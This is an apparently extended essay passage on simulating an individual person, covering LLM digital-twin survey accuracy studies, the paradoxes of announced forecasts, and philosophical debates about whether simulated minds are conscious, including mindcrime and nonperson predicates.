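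The simulations matched 68.85 per cent of the participants' survey answers, while the participants matched 81.25 per cent of their own. Relative to this consistency, the simulations scored 0.85 on average. Simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, points out that the 0.85 covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Nobody tested whether friends could tell the participants from their simulations in conversation, or whether the match would last for years.

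A revision from November 2026 uses a newer language model and adds the participants' answers to other surveys. The table shows the survey results from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The last two columns show the two measures above, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Divided by self-consistency | Distance covered from the baseline |
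|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Simulation from the interview and other surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

The demographic simulation barely improves on guessing the most common answer, despite its respectable score in the third column. The interviews and surveys both clearly improve the predictions. Part of the interviews' success is simple retrieval, because they stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they gave the model some basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

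The simulations did poorly at predicting the participants' choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Extra information about a person didn't help. Park and colleagues blame the simulations' tendency to choose as a purely self-interested player would. In the five experiments, the simulations were good at predicting which effects would be larger, but even those with the most information overestimated the effects by a factor of about five.

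### The digital twins

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building such twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences, 88 of which were repeated in a final session. On the repeated questions, the twins were 71.72 per cent accurate and the people themselves were 81.72 per cent accurate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a score of 0.88. The accuracy measure includes partial credit for near misses, and random answers were 59.17 per cent accurate.

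The twins were often too well informed and too sensible. In one experiment, an irrelevant number affected people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct figure, 54. In another, participants imagined a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people it infects and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 per cent of the people who take it. About 45 per cent of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of the twins.

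Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographic details, 0.734 for simulations given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Almost all of the twins' accuracy therefore came from predictions the language model would have made about anyone.

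The twins did a little better at telling people apart. For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was about 0.20 for the twins, 0.145 for the demographic simulations and 0.08 for those with no personal information. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If a simulation gives 3 for both, it is wrong by one point each time. If it gives 3 and 5, the errors are the same size, but it ranks the two people correctly.

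The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers were too favourable to technology, including the use of algorithms to hire staff.

### Why a good score can hide a poor twin

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why the same twins looked good in one study and poor in another. They compared the twins with a program that predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers. In their reconstruction of the first study, the program reached 92.6 per cent of the participants' own consistency and the twins 89.0 per cent. The average did better than the language model in all four data sets they examined.

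The comparison slightly understates how useful the twins are, because the average comes from people who have already answered the question. Someone with a new question doesn't have that average, but a language model can often guess it fairly well. The guess is useful for estimating what a population thinks, but not for predicting how Ada's answer will differ from her neighbour's.

To find out how much a better twin could achieve, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average from each person's answer and studied what remained. Participants had answered some questions twice, so the researchers could separate lasting differences between people from changes between sessions. About 61 per cent of the variation was lasting, and a twin could in principle predict it. Most of this lasting variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but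 like coriander less. The twins captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers captured 58 per cent.

The twins' predictions still reflected some personal information. In data from the 19 studies, they accounted for 4.44 per cent of the variation around the average answers. When the researchers assigned each person's predictions to somebody else, the figure fell below 0.04 per cent. Training a language model further on people's answers made its predictions more varied but worse at capturing how particular people respond to particular questions.

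Park and colleagues got noticeably better results, perhaps partly because the General Social Survey and their interviews both included many questions about attitudes. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins did far better on ten questions about government policies than on the rest. A simulation built from what someone has said seems to work best on questions that resemble something the person has already discussed.

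Two other papers from 2026 support the warning about averages. In one, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, language models predicted people's personality scores, and most predictions stayed close to the typical score. The clearest exceptions came from GPT-4, but only for some traits. Predictions near the typical score have a low average error because most people are near the middle, so the study looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores.

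Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether researchers who use twins could survey fewer people. They point out that shuffling simulated answers among the participants leaves the average and the spread unchanged but removes all information about who gave which answer. In their tests, twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average. Conversely, a twin that always rates things two points too high may be very useful once it is corrected, which takes only a few real answers.

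Another approach is to train a language model on the results of many psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur this way in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, it improved predictions for new participants and new experiments. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers object that a program can predict people's choices without working as their minds do. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on a general-purpose model. The researchers suggest that the cause may have been the older language model underneath Centaur or the way they presented the questions.

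### What these results mean for a particle-level simulation

The scores of digital twins are almost no guide to how accurate a simulation of Ada's particles would be, because a twin works from things a person has said and the simulation would work from the state of Ada's body. But the same mistakes are possible in testing both. If Ada and most other people press green, the simulation could get an excellent score without capturing anything particular to her.

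Ahn and colleagues assume that changes in a person's answers from one session to the next are noise that no simulation can predict. This is reasonable for a twin built from old interviews, which contain no information about how someone slept last night, but it would have to change for a particle-level simulation. That simulation starts from Ada's state today, so it might predict that she will be irritable and give a different answer from last week's. It could then match her answers more often than she repeats them, and a score above 1 would be a real achievement. To distinguish this from the easier way of scoring above 1, the testers could check whether the simulation correctly predicts which days her answers change.

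Even predicting every press correctly wouldn't show whether the readout for Ada's beliefs was correct. Forecasts that give a probability are also harder to check, because nobody can return the real Ada to the same state and repeat the test. If a forecast gives her a 70 per cent chance of pressing green, the testers can check it only by grouping it with similar forecasts and seeing whether she presses green in about 70 per cent of those cases.

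### Why Ada can defy a forecast in a deterministic world

These tests all assume that Ada doesn't know the forecast. Now suppose a screen in the room shows it to her, and she dislikes being predicted. The simulation might then give the following results.

| What the screen shows | What Ada presses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Green |
| "Green" | Red |
| "Red" | Green |

If the original forecast assumed a blank screen, showing it to Ada makes it false. Each row of the table is still compatible with complete determinism, so the false forecast doesn't show that she has escaped the laws of physics. Light from the screen enters her eyes and changes her brain, so she no longer develops from the state that the forecast assumed. A simple machine that nobody would think had free will could do the same. An engineer could connect a light sensor to a motor so that a green light makes the motor push the red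 button and a red light makes it push the green one.

Even if the forecaster includes the screen in the simulation, she can't show Ada a correct forecast, because the table contains no colour that Ada will press after seeing it. She can still know exactly what Ada will do. If she decides to show "green", she can write "red" on paper and keep it in her pocket.

In a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, Karl Popper argued for a related limit, that even in a world of classical physics, a calculating machine couldn't predict all of its own future states. If someone gives the machine a full description of its present state, storing the description changes that state and makes the description out of date. Popper considered this a form of indeterminism, but it seems clearer to say that a system can be determined even if no part of it can predict everything. The limit matters less for Ada if the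 computer affects the room only through the screen, because the forecaster can then treat each possible message as an input without simulating the computer itself.

### Whether Ada should believe the forecast

In 1960 the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that an agent need not accept such a forecast of her own choice, even if her brain is as mechanical as clockwork. Suppose a complete description of Ada's brain implies that she will press green. If she came to believe it, her brain would change and the description would no longer fit. The forecaster could adjust the description to allow for her belief, but it would then be accurate only if she believed it. Ada wouldn't be mistaken to reject it, because by rejecting it she would make it false. MacKay concluded that there is no complete description of her future that she would be mistaken to reject, and that her choice is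 in this sense logically indeterminate for her.

This is a good argument that Ada can't treat her decision as a settled fact that she only has to look up. It is less convincing as an argument that there is no fact about what she will do. A sentence can be true even if believing it would make it false. "Ada has no beliefs about giraffes" might be true, but it would become false if she believed it. In the same way, the forecast in the forecaster's pocket can be true, and Ada can agree afterwards that it was.

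Many less detailed predictions would also remain true if she heard them. If the red button has jammed and she badly wants to press something, telling her that she will press green won't change what happens. MacKay's argument is about complete descriptions of the brain, which have to change when the person's beliefs change.

### When Ada works out the forecast herself

Keeping the forecast secret may not stop the agent from defying it. In a 1965 essay, Michael Scriven imagined an agent who wants above all to do the opposite of what a forecaster expects. If Ada is such an agent and has the same information, laws and computing power as the forecaster, she can calculate the secret forecast herself and press the other button. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is in this sense essentially unpredictable, even if determinism is true.

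David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed too much about how long the calculations take. To predict Ada, the forecaster has to follow her calculation to its end. But Ada is calculating what the forecaster will conclude, so she has to follow the forecaster's to its end. For any given Ada, there might be a forecaster who could finish in time, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that both could finish in time against each other. Similarly, for any number there is a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

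This is a strong reply. If Ada runs out of time, she can't be sure of defying the forecast, and if the forecaster runs out of time, there is no forecast to defy. Either outcome depends on who calculates faster, and neither makes Ada unpredictable to everyone. But the reply doesn't apply to the screen, because Ada can read the word "green" and press red without calculating anything.

In 2010, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers returned to the paradox and distinguished prediction from outside the universe from prediction inside it. If the universe is deterministic, an outside observer could in principle predict everything that happens. A predictor inside it may still fail, because its predictions are physical events that can affect what it is trying to predict. This distinction explains the case of the screen well. The forecaster with a note in her pocket resembles the outside observer as long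 as nothing she writes reaches Ada, and she loses this advantage when she puts the note on the screen.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

An announced forecast can still come true if it allows for its own effect. Suppose the screen shows a probability instead of a colour. If it shows a probability p that Ada will press green, her actual probability of doing so is

0.9 − 0.6p.

She likes green, but the more confident the forecast is, the more she resists it. With p = 0, she presses green with probability 0.9. If the forecaster announces 0.9, the probability falls to 0.36. If she announces 0.36 instead, it rises to 0.684. To find a forecast that comes true, she has to solve

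p = 0.9 − 0.6p,

which gives 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625. If the screen shows 0.5625, Ada presses green with exactly that probability. The forecaster could also find the answer by repeatedly announcing the latest result inside the simulation. The sequence 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.4896 and so on jumps back and forth around 0.5625, and its distance from that value shrinks by 40 per cent each time.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used the idea to answer the worry that public forecasts in economics must defeat themselves. A forecast of a high price may lead farmers to grow more, which lowers the price. That year Herbert Simon also applied the idea to election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog. All three showed that if people's reaction changes continuously with the forecast, without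 sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true when published.

For a single probability, this is because the actual probability can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. As the forecast on the screen rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the actual probability starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal somewhere.

An agent who always chooses the option forecast as less likely breaks the continuity condition. Suppose a screen shows Ada the forecast probability that she will press green, and she presses red if it is above 0.5 and green otherwise. Her response is deterministic, so her actual probability of pressing green is always 0 or 1, and any forecast between those values is wrong. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also wrong, because she presses green when shown 0 and red when shown 1. If she instead tossed a fair coin when shown exactly 0.5, that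 forecast would be correct.

Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it, because she has to know how Ada would react to each possible message. The forecaster could learn this by putting the messages on the simulated screen one at a time and running the simulation from many starting states, but only if the simulation reproduces Ada's reactions correctly.

### Testing a forecast that Ada has heard

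A forecast is a poor test of the simulation if the agent sees it before acting. Suppose Ada always presses the colour forecast on the screen. Every forecast then comes true, including one chosen by tossing a coin, so a perfect record doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. If she instead always presses a different colour, every forecast is wrong, even if the simulation is perfect.

The testers can avoid both problems by separating the message from the forecast. Before each visit, the simulation predicts what Ada will do if the screen shows "green", if it shows "red" and if it stays blank. The testers seal these three forecasts in an envelope and then choose the message at random. After Ada presses a button, they check the sealed forecast for the message she saw. A good simulation could pass this test with either Ada, because even a defiant Ada can fulfil the forecast "if the screen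 shows green, she will press red".

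## Whether the simulation can take the agent's place

Suppose the simulation passes every test, predicting Ada's presses whether or not she is rested, whether or not there is a wasp on the button, and whatever message the screen shows her. Even then, whether it can take her place depends on what people need her for.

### Three kinds of replacement

A simulation could replace Ada in three senses:

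- as a source of answers, so that people consult the simulation instead of asking or watching her;
- as a worker, so that the computer does in the world what she used to do;
- as an agent, so that there is another being like her, with its own beliefs, aims and experiences.

Suppose Ada is a lifeguard, and her manager wants to know whether she would notice a swimmer in trouble at the far end of the pool. He could run a simulation of Ada and the pool, see that the simulated Ada dives in after six seconds, and have his answer without disturbing her. But the simulation can't take Ada's place when someone is really drowning, because it can't pull them out of the water.

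To do Ada's job, the computer would need cameras over the pool and a robot that could swim. It would also have to keep pace with events, which rules out a particle-level simulation that takes centuries to simulate ten seconds. It would also have to respond to things that were not in any scan of her, such as the swimmer.

A machine could also do Ada's job without predicting her. An alarm and a mechanical hoist might rescue more swimmers than she does, but they wouldn't show what she would have done. Some of her other tasks are hard to hand over because they require her authorization. A robot controlled by the simulation could reproduce her signature perfectly, but if it signed a lease, Ada wouldn't owe rent unless she had agreed to let it sign for her.

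Being an agent doesn't depend on either of these abilities. A newborn baby has experiences, but can't predict Ada's choices or guard a pool. Nor would another agent like Ada have to be Ada. If the simulation has a mind, it presumably remembers her childhood and thinks it is her, while she carries on with her life elsewhere. (Aaronson's argument about copying quantum states, if it succeeded, would rule out a perfect copy of her, but not another agent of the same kind.)

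Correct forecasts therefore don't show whether the simulation could replace the agent in the other two ways. Its ability to do her work depends mostly on engineering and on other people's consent. Whether it would be another agent depends on what a mind is, which philosophers have long debated.

### Searle's room and the water pipes

The best-known argument that a program can't be a mind is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols are questions and answers. With a good enough rulebook, his answers would look exactly like a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand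 a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program doesn't understand Chinese either, since he is doing everything it does.

Searle means his argument to cover every program, including one that copies a brain, and not only peculiar ones like Block's look-up table. He imagines a program that reproduces the firing at each synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions. Instead of a stock of symbols, the man in the room now has a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. He looks up which valves to open and close, and the right Chinese answer comes out. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and it seems absurd to say that the pipes do. In Searle's view, the program has copied the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause thoughts. Copying the pattern in more detail, particle by particle, would presumably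 not give the program that power.

More generally, simulating a process usually doesn't produce it. A simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. On this view, when a simulation represents Ada as thirsty, nobody is actually thirsty, and real water would not change what the simulation represents.

Searle denies that running the right program could ever be enough by itself to make a machine think. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He also allows that Martians might have minds made of different stuff, just as some chemical other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis.

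### Rain and arithmetic

Some processes do occur whenever someone simulates them accurately enough. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 really adds them and gets 42. The simulated chip that Jonas and Kording studied ran *Donkey Kong*. Rain makes people wet because of what it is made of, but addition is a series of steps, so anything that carries out the steps has done the addition. The question is whether having a mind is also a matter of carrying out certain steps, or whether it depends on what the mind is made of.

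Searle would not accept even the calculator as a helpful example. He thinks an adding machine understands nothing, because its symbols stand for numbers only in the minds of the people who use it. That is a reasonable view of understanding, but the simulated calculator still carries out the process as fully as the real one does. The rainstorm example therefore can't show by itself that simulated thinking isn't thinking.

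The answer may also differ between mental activities. Working out that 8,051 is 83 times 97 seems much like arithmetic, while feeling a wasp sting seems more like getting wet. A simulated Ada might therefore solve the problem as well as the real Ada but feel nothing when a simulated wasp stings her.

Another common reply is that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, outside the room, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

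This answer is less convincing when the rulebook contains the laws of physics and the man is calculating what Ada's particles do. Nobody would expect him to learn from the calculations that she wants to go home. If anyone wants to go home, it is the simulated Ada, so his ignorance is poor evidence that she doesn't. This is still true if he does the calculations in his head, because something inside him can have a property that he lacks.

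Searle also asks what positive reason there is to think that such a system understands anything. If taking in inputs, processing them by rules and producing the right outputs were enough, he says, his stomach might understand things too. This is a good challenge to people who rely on input and output alone. Someone who defends the simulated Ada can point to much more, because the simulation's parts correspond to the parts of a woman who does have thoughts, and a stomach's parts don't, as far as anyone knows. The defender still has to show that this correspondence is enough for understanding.

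Searle argues that giving the computer a body doesn't settle whether it has a mind. He imagines himself inside a robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some of those he sends out move the arms. He doesn't know this, and he still only follows the rulebook. He admits that if we met a robot that behaved like a person, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind, but only until we learned how it worked. So on his view, even if a robot lifeguard did Ada's job for years, its success wouldn't show that it was anything like her.

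### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers tries to provide the positive reason that Searle asks for. He argues that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organization at a fine enough level of detail. A description of a system's functional organization lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on signals from outside, but not what the parts are made of. The description is fine enough if it determines how the system would behave, and Chalmers expects that a description of the brain's neurons would do.

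Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon copy of Ada with the same organization would feel nothing. Surgeons could turn Ada into such a copy one neuron at a time. They replace the first neuron with a chip that responds to incoming signals just as the neuron did, and add devices that convert chemical signals into digital ones and back. Then they replace its neighbour and let the two chips communicate directly. They continue until no neurons are left. Ada has rich experiences at the start and, by assumption, none at the end. Her behaviour stays the same throughout because her organization does.

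Either her experiences vanished suddenly or they faded. If they vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out her whole field of vision, and a surgeon could turn that field on and off by swapping the neuron in and out. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Even in a chaotic system, where a small change can have large effects, changes of intermediate size have intermediate effects.

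If her experiences faded, at some stage Ada saw the green button as a murky grey while telling everyone how bright it was. Chalmers describes a man in this condition, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' vivid red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and brown, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. He is conscious and rational, and his brain functions normally, but he is mistaken about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers accepts that this involves no contradiction, but he thinks it much more likely that the experiences never fade.

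Chalmers has a second argument, against the idea that chips might give Ada different experiences instead of none. Suppose surgeons install a silicon duplicate of part of her visual system, with a switch between it and the original neurons. If the duplicate produces blue experiences where the neurons produce red ones, flicking the switch back and forth makes the red button look blue to her, then red again. But because her organization stays the same, she never remarks on the change or even seems to notice it. Chalmers considers this even less plausible than fading.

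Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees. The rest of Ada's brain receives exactly the same signals whichever way the switch is set, so he doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in her experience. This objection seems fair, because anyone who thinks the chips might change her experience already expects her signals to stay the same, and would hardly expect her to report the change. But they then have to accept that people can be badly wrong about what they are currently seeing, which is more surprising than being wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings.

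Chalmers offers both arguments as reasons to find his principle plausible, not as proofs. He also asks only what the laws of nature allow. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only beings made of cells are conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organization. Chalmers could therefore be right about Ada's organization even if the surgeons found that no chip could do a neuron's job.

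### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, thinks the perfect brain simulation that Chalmers imagines has a serious problem, because it isn't clear how exact the timing has to be. A chip might respond a tenth of a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or two chips might fire slightly less in step. Godfrey-Smith argues that such replacements will always change the system a little, and will also change its behaviour, if only by a millisecond or a millimetre. As these changes accumulate, experience may also change or fade.

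Godfrey-Smith suspects that timing matters a great deal in the brain. The fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen studies both the firing of individual neurons and a slower, rhythmic movement of electric charge across many cells at once, which is too weak to make them fire. The rhythms make each neuron more or less likely to fire, and the firing alters the rhythms. A neuron may take part in one group's activity if it fires at one moment, and in another group's if it fires slightly later. Godfrey-Smith says he would bet on a picture like this, but he doesn't claim that anyone has proved it or that it shows Chalmers's principle to be false. He aims to show that the usual thought experiments give us no good reason to believe that minds can exist in many different materials.

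The objection is weaker against Joe than it first appears. If Ada's reports shift by a few milliseconds while the green button fades to grey, she is still wrong about almost everything she sees, which is what Chalmers found so implausible. If her behaviour changes a lot, the chips haven't preserved her organization, and his principle doesn't apply to her. So the objection doesn't refute the principle, but it makes it doubtful that any real chip would meet its condition.

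In Godfrey-Smith's view, even a particle-level simulation that follows every charged atom contributing to the rhythms has this problem. He distinguishes representing a process from realizing it, which means having a version of the process actually take place. A computer could store the strength of a brain rhythm at a million points and update the numbers very quickly, but nothing in the computer would be oscillating as the brain does. He thinks experience needs some version of the process itself, with the right physical relations between its parts.

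### From a network of chips to a program

Even if the surgeons succeeded, they would have built a network with one chip for each neuron. The simulation of Ada is a program on a general-purpose computer, which contains no such network. Beisbart argues that the parts of such a computer don't interact as the parts of a brain do, and adds that the computer may store the same quantity in different places at different times. When it does, no particular part of the hardware corresponds to a particular neuron.

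Beisbart poses a dilemma for people who think the hardware would be conscious. Suppose we collect all the hardware states that correspond to Ada's being conscious. They may have very little in common physically, apart from leading to the right kind of output. He compares such a collection to "grue", a colour the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue, but nobody expects emeralds found after that date to be blue. Properties this artificial don't seem to feature in laws of nature, so it would be strange if one of them produced consciousness.

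If instead only the computer's ordinary physical properties matter, then simulating a brain has nothing to do with whether the computer is conscious. A computer that simulates Ada is physically much like one that simulates a galaxy, so if the first is conscious, the second should be too. Transistors are also a little like neurons, but that doesn't help, because, as Beisbart notes, several partial similarities don't necessarily add up to a close one.

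Beisbart's argument doesn't apply to the surgeons' chips, which are connected the way the neurons were. But someone who agrees with Chalmers could try to extend the series of small steps. After replacing all the neurons, the surgeons let two neighbouring chips share one processor, which does the work of each in turn. Then they merge more and more chips, until a single fast processor updates a long list of numbers. Ada's behaviour never changes, so one can ask again when her experiences are supposed to have faded.

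Beisbart's supporters could reply that these mergers do change Ada's organization, because parts that used to affect each other directly now do so only through a processor and a stored program. Whether they are right depends on whether such an indirect connection counts as the same connection, and Chalmers's definition doesn't obviously settle that. His argument gives a fairly good reason to think that Ada would keep her experiences as a network of working chips, and a weaker reason to think that a program on an ordinary computer would have them.

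### The simulated blankets

Even if the simulated Ada has a mind, it might differ from the real Ada in what it can look after. Sahil, a critic of the view that minds are programs, illustrates this with someone lying in bed and trying to stay comfortable.

Suppose Ada is too warm, so she pushes off a blanket and opens the window. Without her knowledge, a superintelligent alien then scans her and her surroundings down to the molecules and starts a perfect simulation of them on a computer that stops working if it overheats. The simulated Ada wants to go on living as much as the real one does, and she keeps adjusting the simulated blankets and window, but this doesn't cool the computer. Her thoughts about temperature are about the simulated room, while her survival depends on the temperature of a computer she doesn't know exists.

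The simulated Ada can't look after the machine she runs on unless somebody tells her about it. The alien could do so, but the real Ada hasn't received any such message, so the two would begin to behave differently and the simulation would no longer be perfect. Sahil sees this as a dilemma for people who think that a mind is only a program.

The same difficulty affects the surgeons' chips. If Ada falls ill, the chips may need a different kind of care from neurons, and a doctor who doesn't know about them might put her in a scanner that damages them. The claim that she would notice no difference depends on nobody telling her about the operation. It also leaves out how the chips get their power. A chip that matched a neuron's use of energy as well as its firing would be much harder to build.

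The writer who published Sahil's argument accepts that it exposes a technical flaw in some defences of simulated minds, but thinks the flaw is easily repaired by telling the simulation that it is one. The simulated Ada would then learn to distinguish two things she used to call "temperature", one that matters when she chooses a blanket and another that matters when someone asks her how warm to keep the computer room.

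Sahil claims only that this is harder than it sounds, not that it is impossible. His reason is that knowing about something isn't the same as caring about it. People know they are made of atoms, for example, but they don't mind that a friend has different atoms from last year. The writer replies that people use instruments such as microscopes and thermometers to deal with things they can't sense. The reply seems right in Ada's case. She can't feel her blood pressure, but if a doctor told her it was dangerously high, she would probably take a tablet. The simulated Ada could likewise watch a dial that showed the computer's temperature and turn a knob that controlled its fan. The alien would have to install both first, however, and until then the simulated Ada could worry about the temperature but not measure or change it.

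Readers raised two other objections. One pointed out that in an atom-by-atom simulation, simulated temperature affects the simulated Ada just as real temperature affects the real one. If she gets too cold, she shivers, and if she gets much colder, she dies within the simulation. She therefore still wants to stay alive, whatever happens to the computer. Another said that people can suspect they are in a simulation without being told, and can try to be interesting or helpful to whoever might be running it, which would be an odd way of looking after the computer.

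The dilemma is also less troublesome if people distinguish between the kinds of replacement. To predict Ada, they need a simulation that knows only what she knows, whereas a simulation that can look after itself has to know where it is. The dilemma does show that no single run can do both jobs for long, but people can save the starting state and run it twice, telling only one copy that it is a simulation. That copy also gives a conditional forecast of what Ada would do if someone convinced her that she was a simulation.

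### Two kinds of functionalism

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. Hunger, for instance, is whatever state results from a lack of food and makes an agent look for some. Functionalists disagree about how detailed such a definition should be.

According to coarse-grained functionalism, a system has a mental state if it fits a fairly abstract description of how the mind processes information, whatever its hardware. A robot that seeks its charger when its battery is low might then have something much like hunger. According to fine-grained functionalism, the description has to include much more of the underlying biology, such as exact timing, chemistry, and the way each cell uses energy to keep itself alive. The robot's battery reading would leave out most of what happens in a hungry body.

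(The names can mislead, because Chalmers also speaks of "fine-grained" organization. He means detailed enough to fix behaviour, and he thinks that an account of the neurons is probably sufficient, so he is much closer to the coarse-grained side.)

Daniel Dennett spent most of his career on the coarse-grained side, but late in life he showed some sympathy for the other side. In a review of *Incomplete Nature*, a 2011 book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, he seemed to accept part of Deacon's case for the importance of biology. In a talk the same year as the review, he compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because every transistor receives power whether or not it has been useful. He suggested that a brain is more like a capitalist economy, in which neurons have to compete for energy, and that this competition may be essential to intelligence.

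It isn't clear how much this changes. Programmers have simulated competition for decades, for example in programs that breed and select other programs. Neurons receive a basic supply of energy and don't seem to die just from being idle. It also may not have been Deacon who changed Dennett's mind, since Dennett had expressed a similar view in a 2008 essay.

The particle-level simulation of Ada is an awkward case for the fine-grained view. It simulates all of the biology, including each cell taking in sugar and repairing its membrane. A fine-grained functionalist who thinks only the pattern matters should therefore accept the simulation as a mind, however much the computer differs from a cell. A fine-grained functionalist who rejects it has to say, as Godfrey-Smith does, that the cells' work must actually happen somewhere. That may be true, but it makes the view much less like functionalism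 and more like Searle's.

### When a forecast might be a person

It could be a disaster if the simulated Ada has a mind, even though that possibility has so far seemed like a success for the people who built her. The forecaster ran the simulation from 1,000 slightly different starting states to estimate the chance of "green". If each run contained a person, the forecaster created 1,000 people and deleted them after ten seconds. Other researchers would have been experimenting on a person when they gave the simulated Ada sedatives, silenced parts of her brain and put wasps in her way.

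The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Nonperson Predicates* in December 2008. He was worried about an AI system that tries to predict the people around it. Astronomers predicted the planets accurately once they could follow a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment. To predict people equally well, an AI system might build models of them detailed enough to be people too. If asked whether it was conscious, such a model of Yudkowsky would say yes, for much the same reason that he does. The system might also try millions of such models and discard each one that predicted wrongly.

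Nick Bostrom calls this kind of wrong "mindcrime", meaning moral harm done by a computer's own processing, for example because the program contains conscious beings who suffer. The harm doesn't depend on whether the model is the same person as its target, so a simulation that predicts Ada badly could still be a conscious being who suffers.

Yudkowsky proposed to guard against this with a nonperson predicate, a test that can certify that a program is not a person. It works like this:

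- if the program is a person, the test must return 1;
- if the program is not a person, the test may return either 0 or 1.

A result of 0 therefore means that the program is definitely not a person, while a result of 1 leaves the question open. The test can return 1 for any number of harmless programs, as long as it never returns 0 for a person. If researchers have several such tests, a 0 from any of them is enough to show that the program isn't a person. Researchers don't need a complete theory of consciousness to build such a test, only enough knowledge to recognise some programs that clearly lack consciousness.

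A test that returns 1 for everything meets both conditions, but it would forbid every forecast. A useful test would return 0 for the table of Ada's past presses and for as many better predictors as possible. Yudkowsky said he had no such test to offer. One is hard to find partly because it can't approve a whole family of programs, such as all simulations of gravity, since an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs a person. The test also mustn't create a person while checking for one, as it might if it ran the program to find out whether the program was conscious.

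One reader asked why people couldn't leave the problem to an AI system. Yudkowsky replied that the system would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Another reader objected that he was treating personhood as all or nothing, whereas most people care somewhat about a dog and a little about a fly. This is a good objection, because a simulated dog in pain would pass a test that excludes only persons, and running it might still be wrong.

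### Why a cheaper forecast is not always a safe one

Forecasters can often avoid the problem, because they rarely need a complete simulation. Anyone who knows which button unlocks the door can predict most of Ada's presses without tracking her neurons. An efficient program might also work with probabilities for many possible Adas at once, without calculating what any one of them thinks or feels. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a system should be free to reason about a model in general terms as long as it doesn't run the model, and Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was important.

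But a program can leave out much of Ada and still contain a mind. Chalmers thinks that simulating neurons may be enough, without the molecular detail, and perhaps something coarser than neurons would do. Yudkowsky says nobody knows that a model full of abstractions couldn't be conscious, though it would be very convenient if that were true. Even if the program replaces Ada's memory with a rough summary, the remaining parts may interact in whatever way consciousness requires. Yudkowsky also asks whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can have experiences. If it isn't, a crude model might be conscious without being much like Ada.

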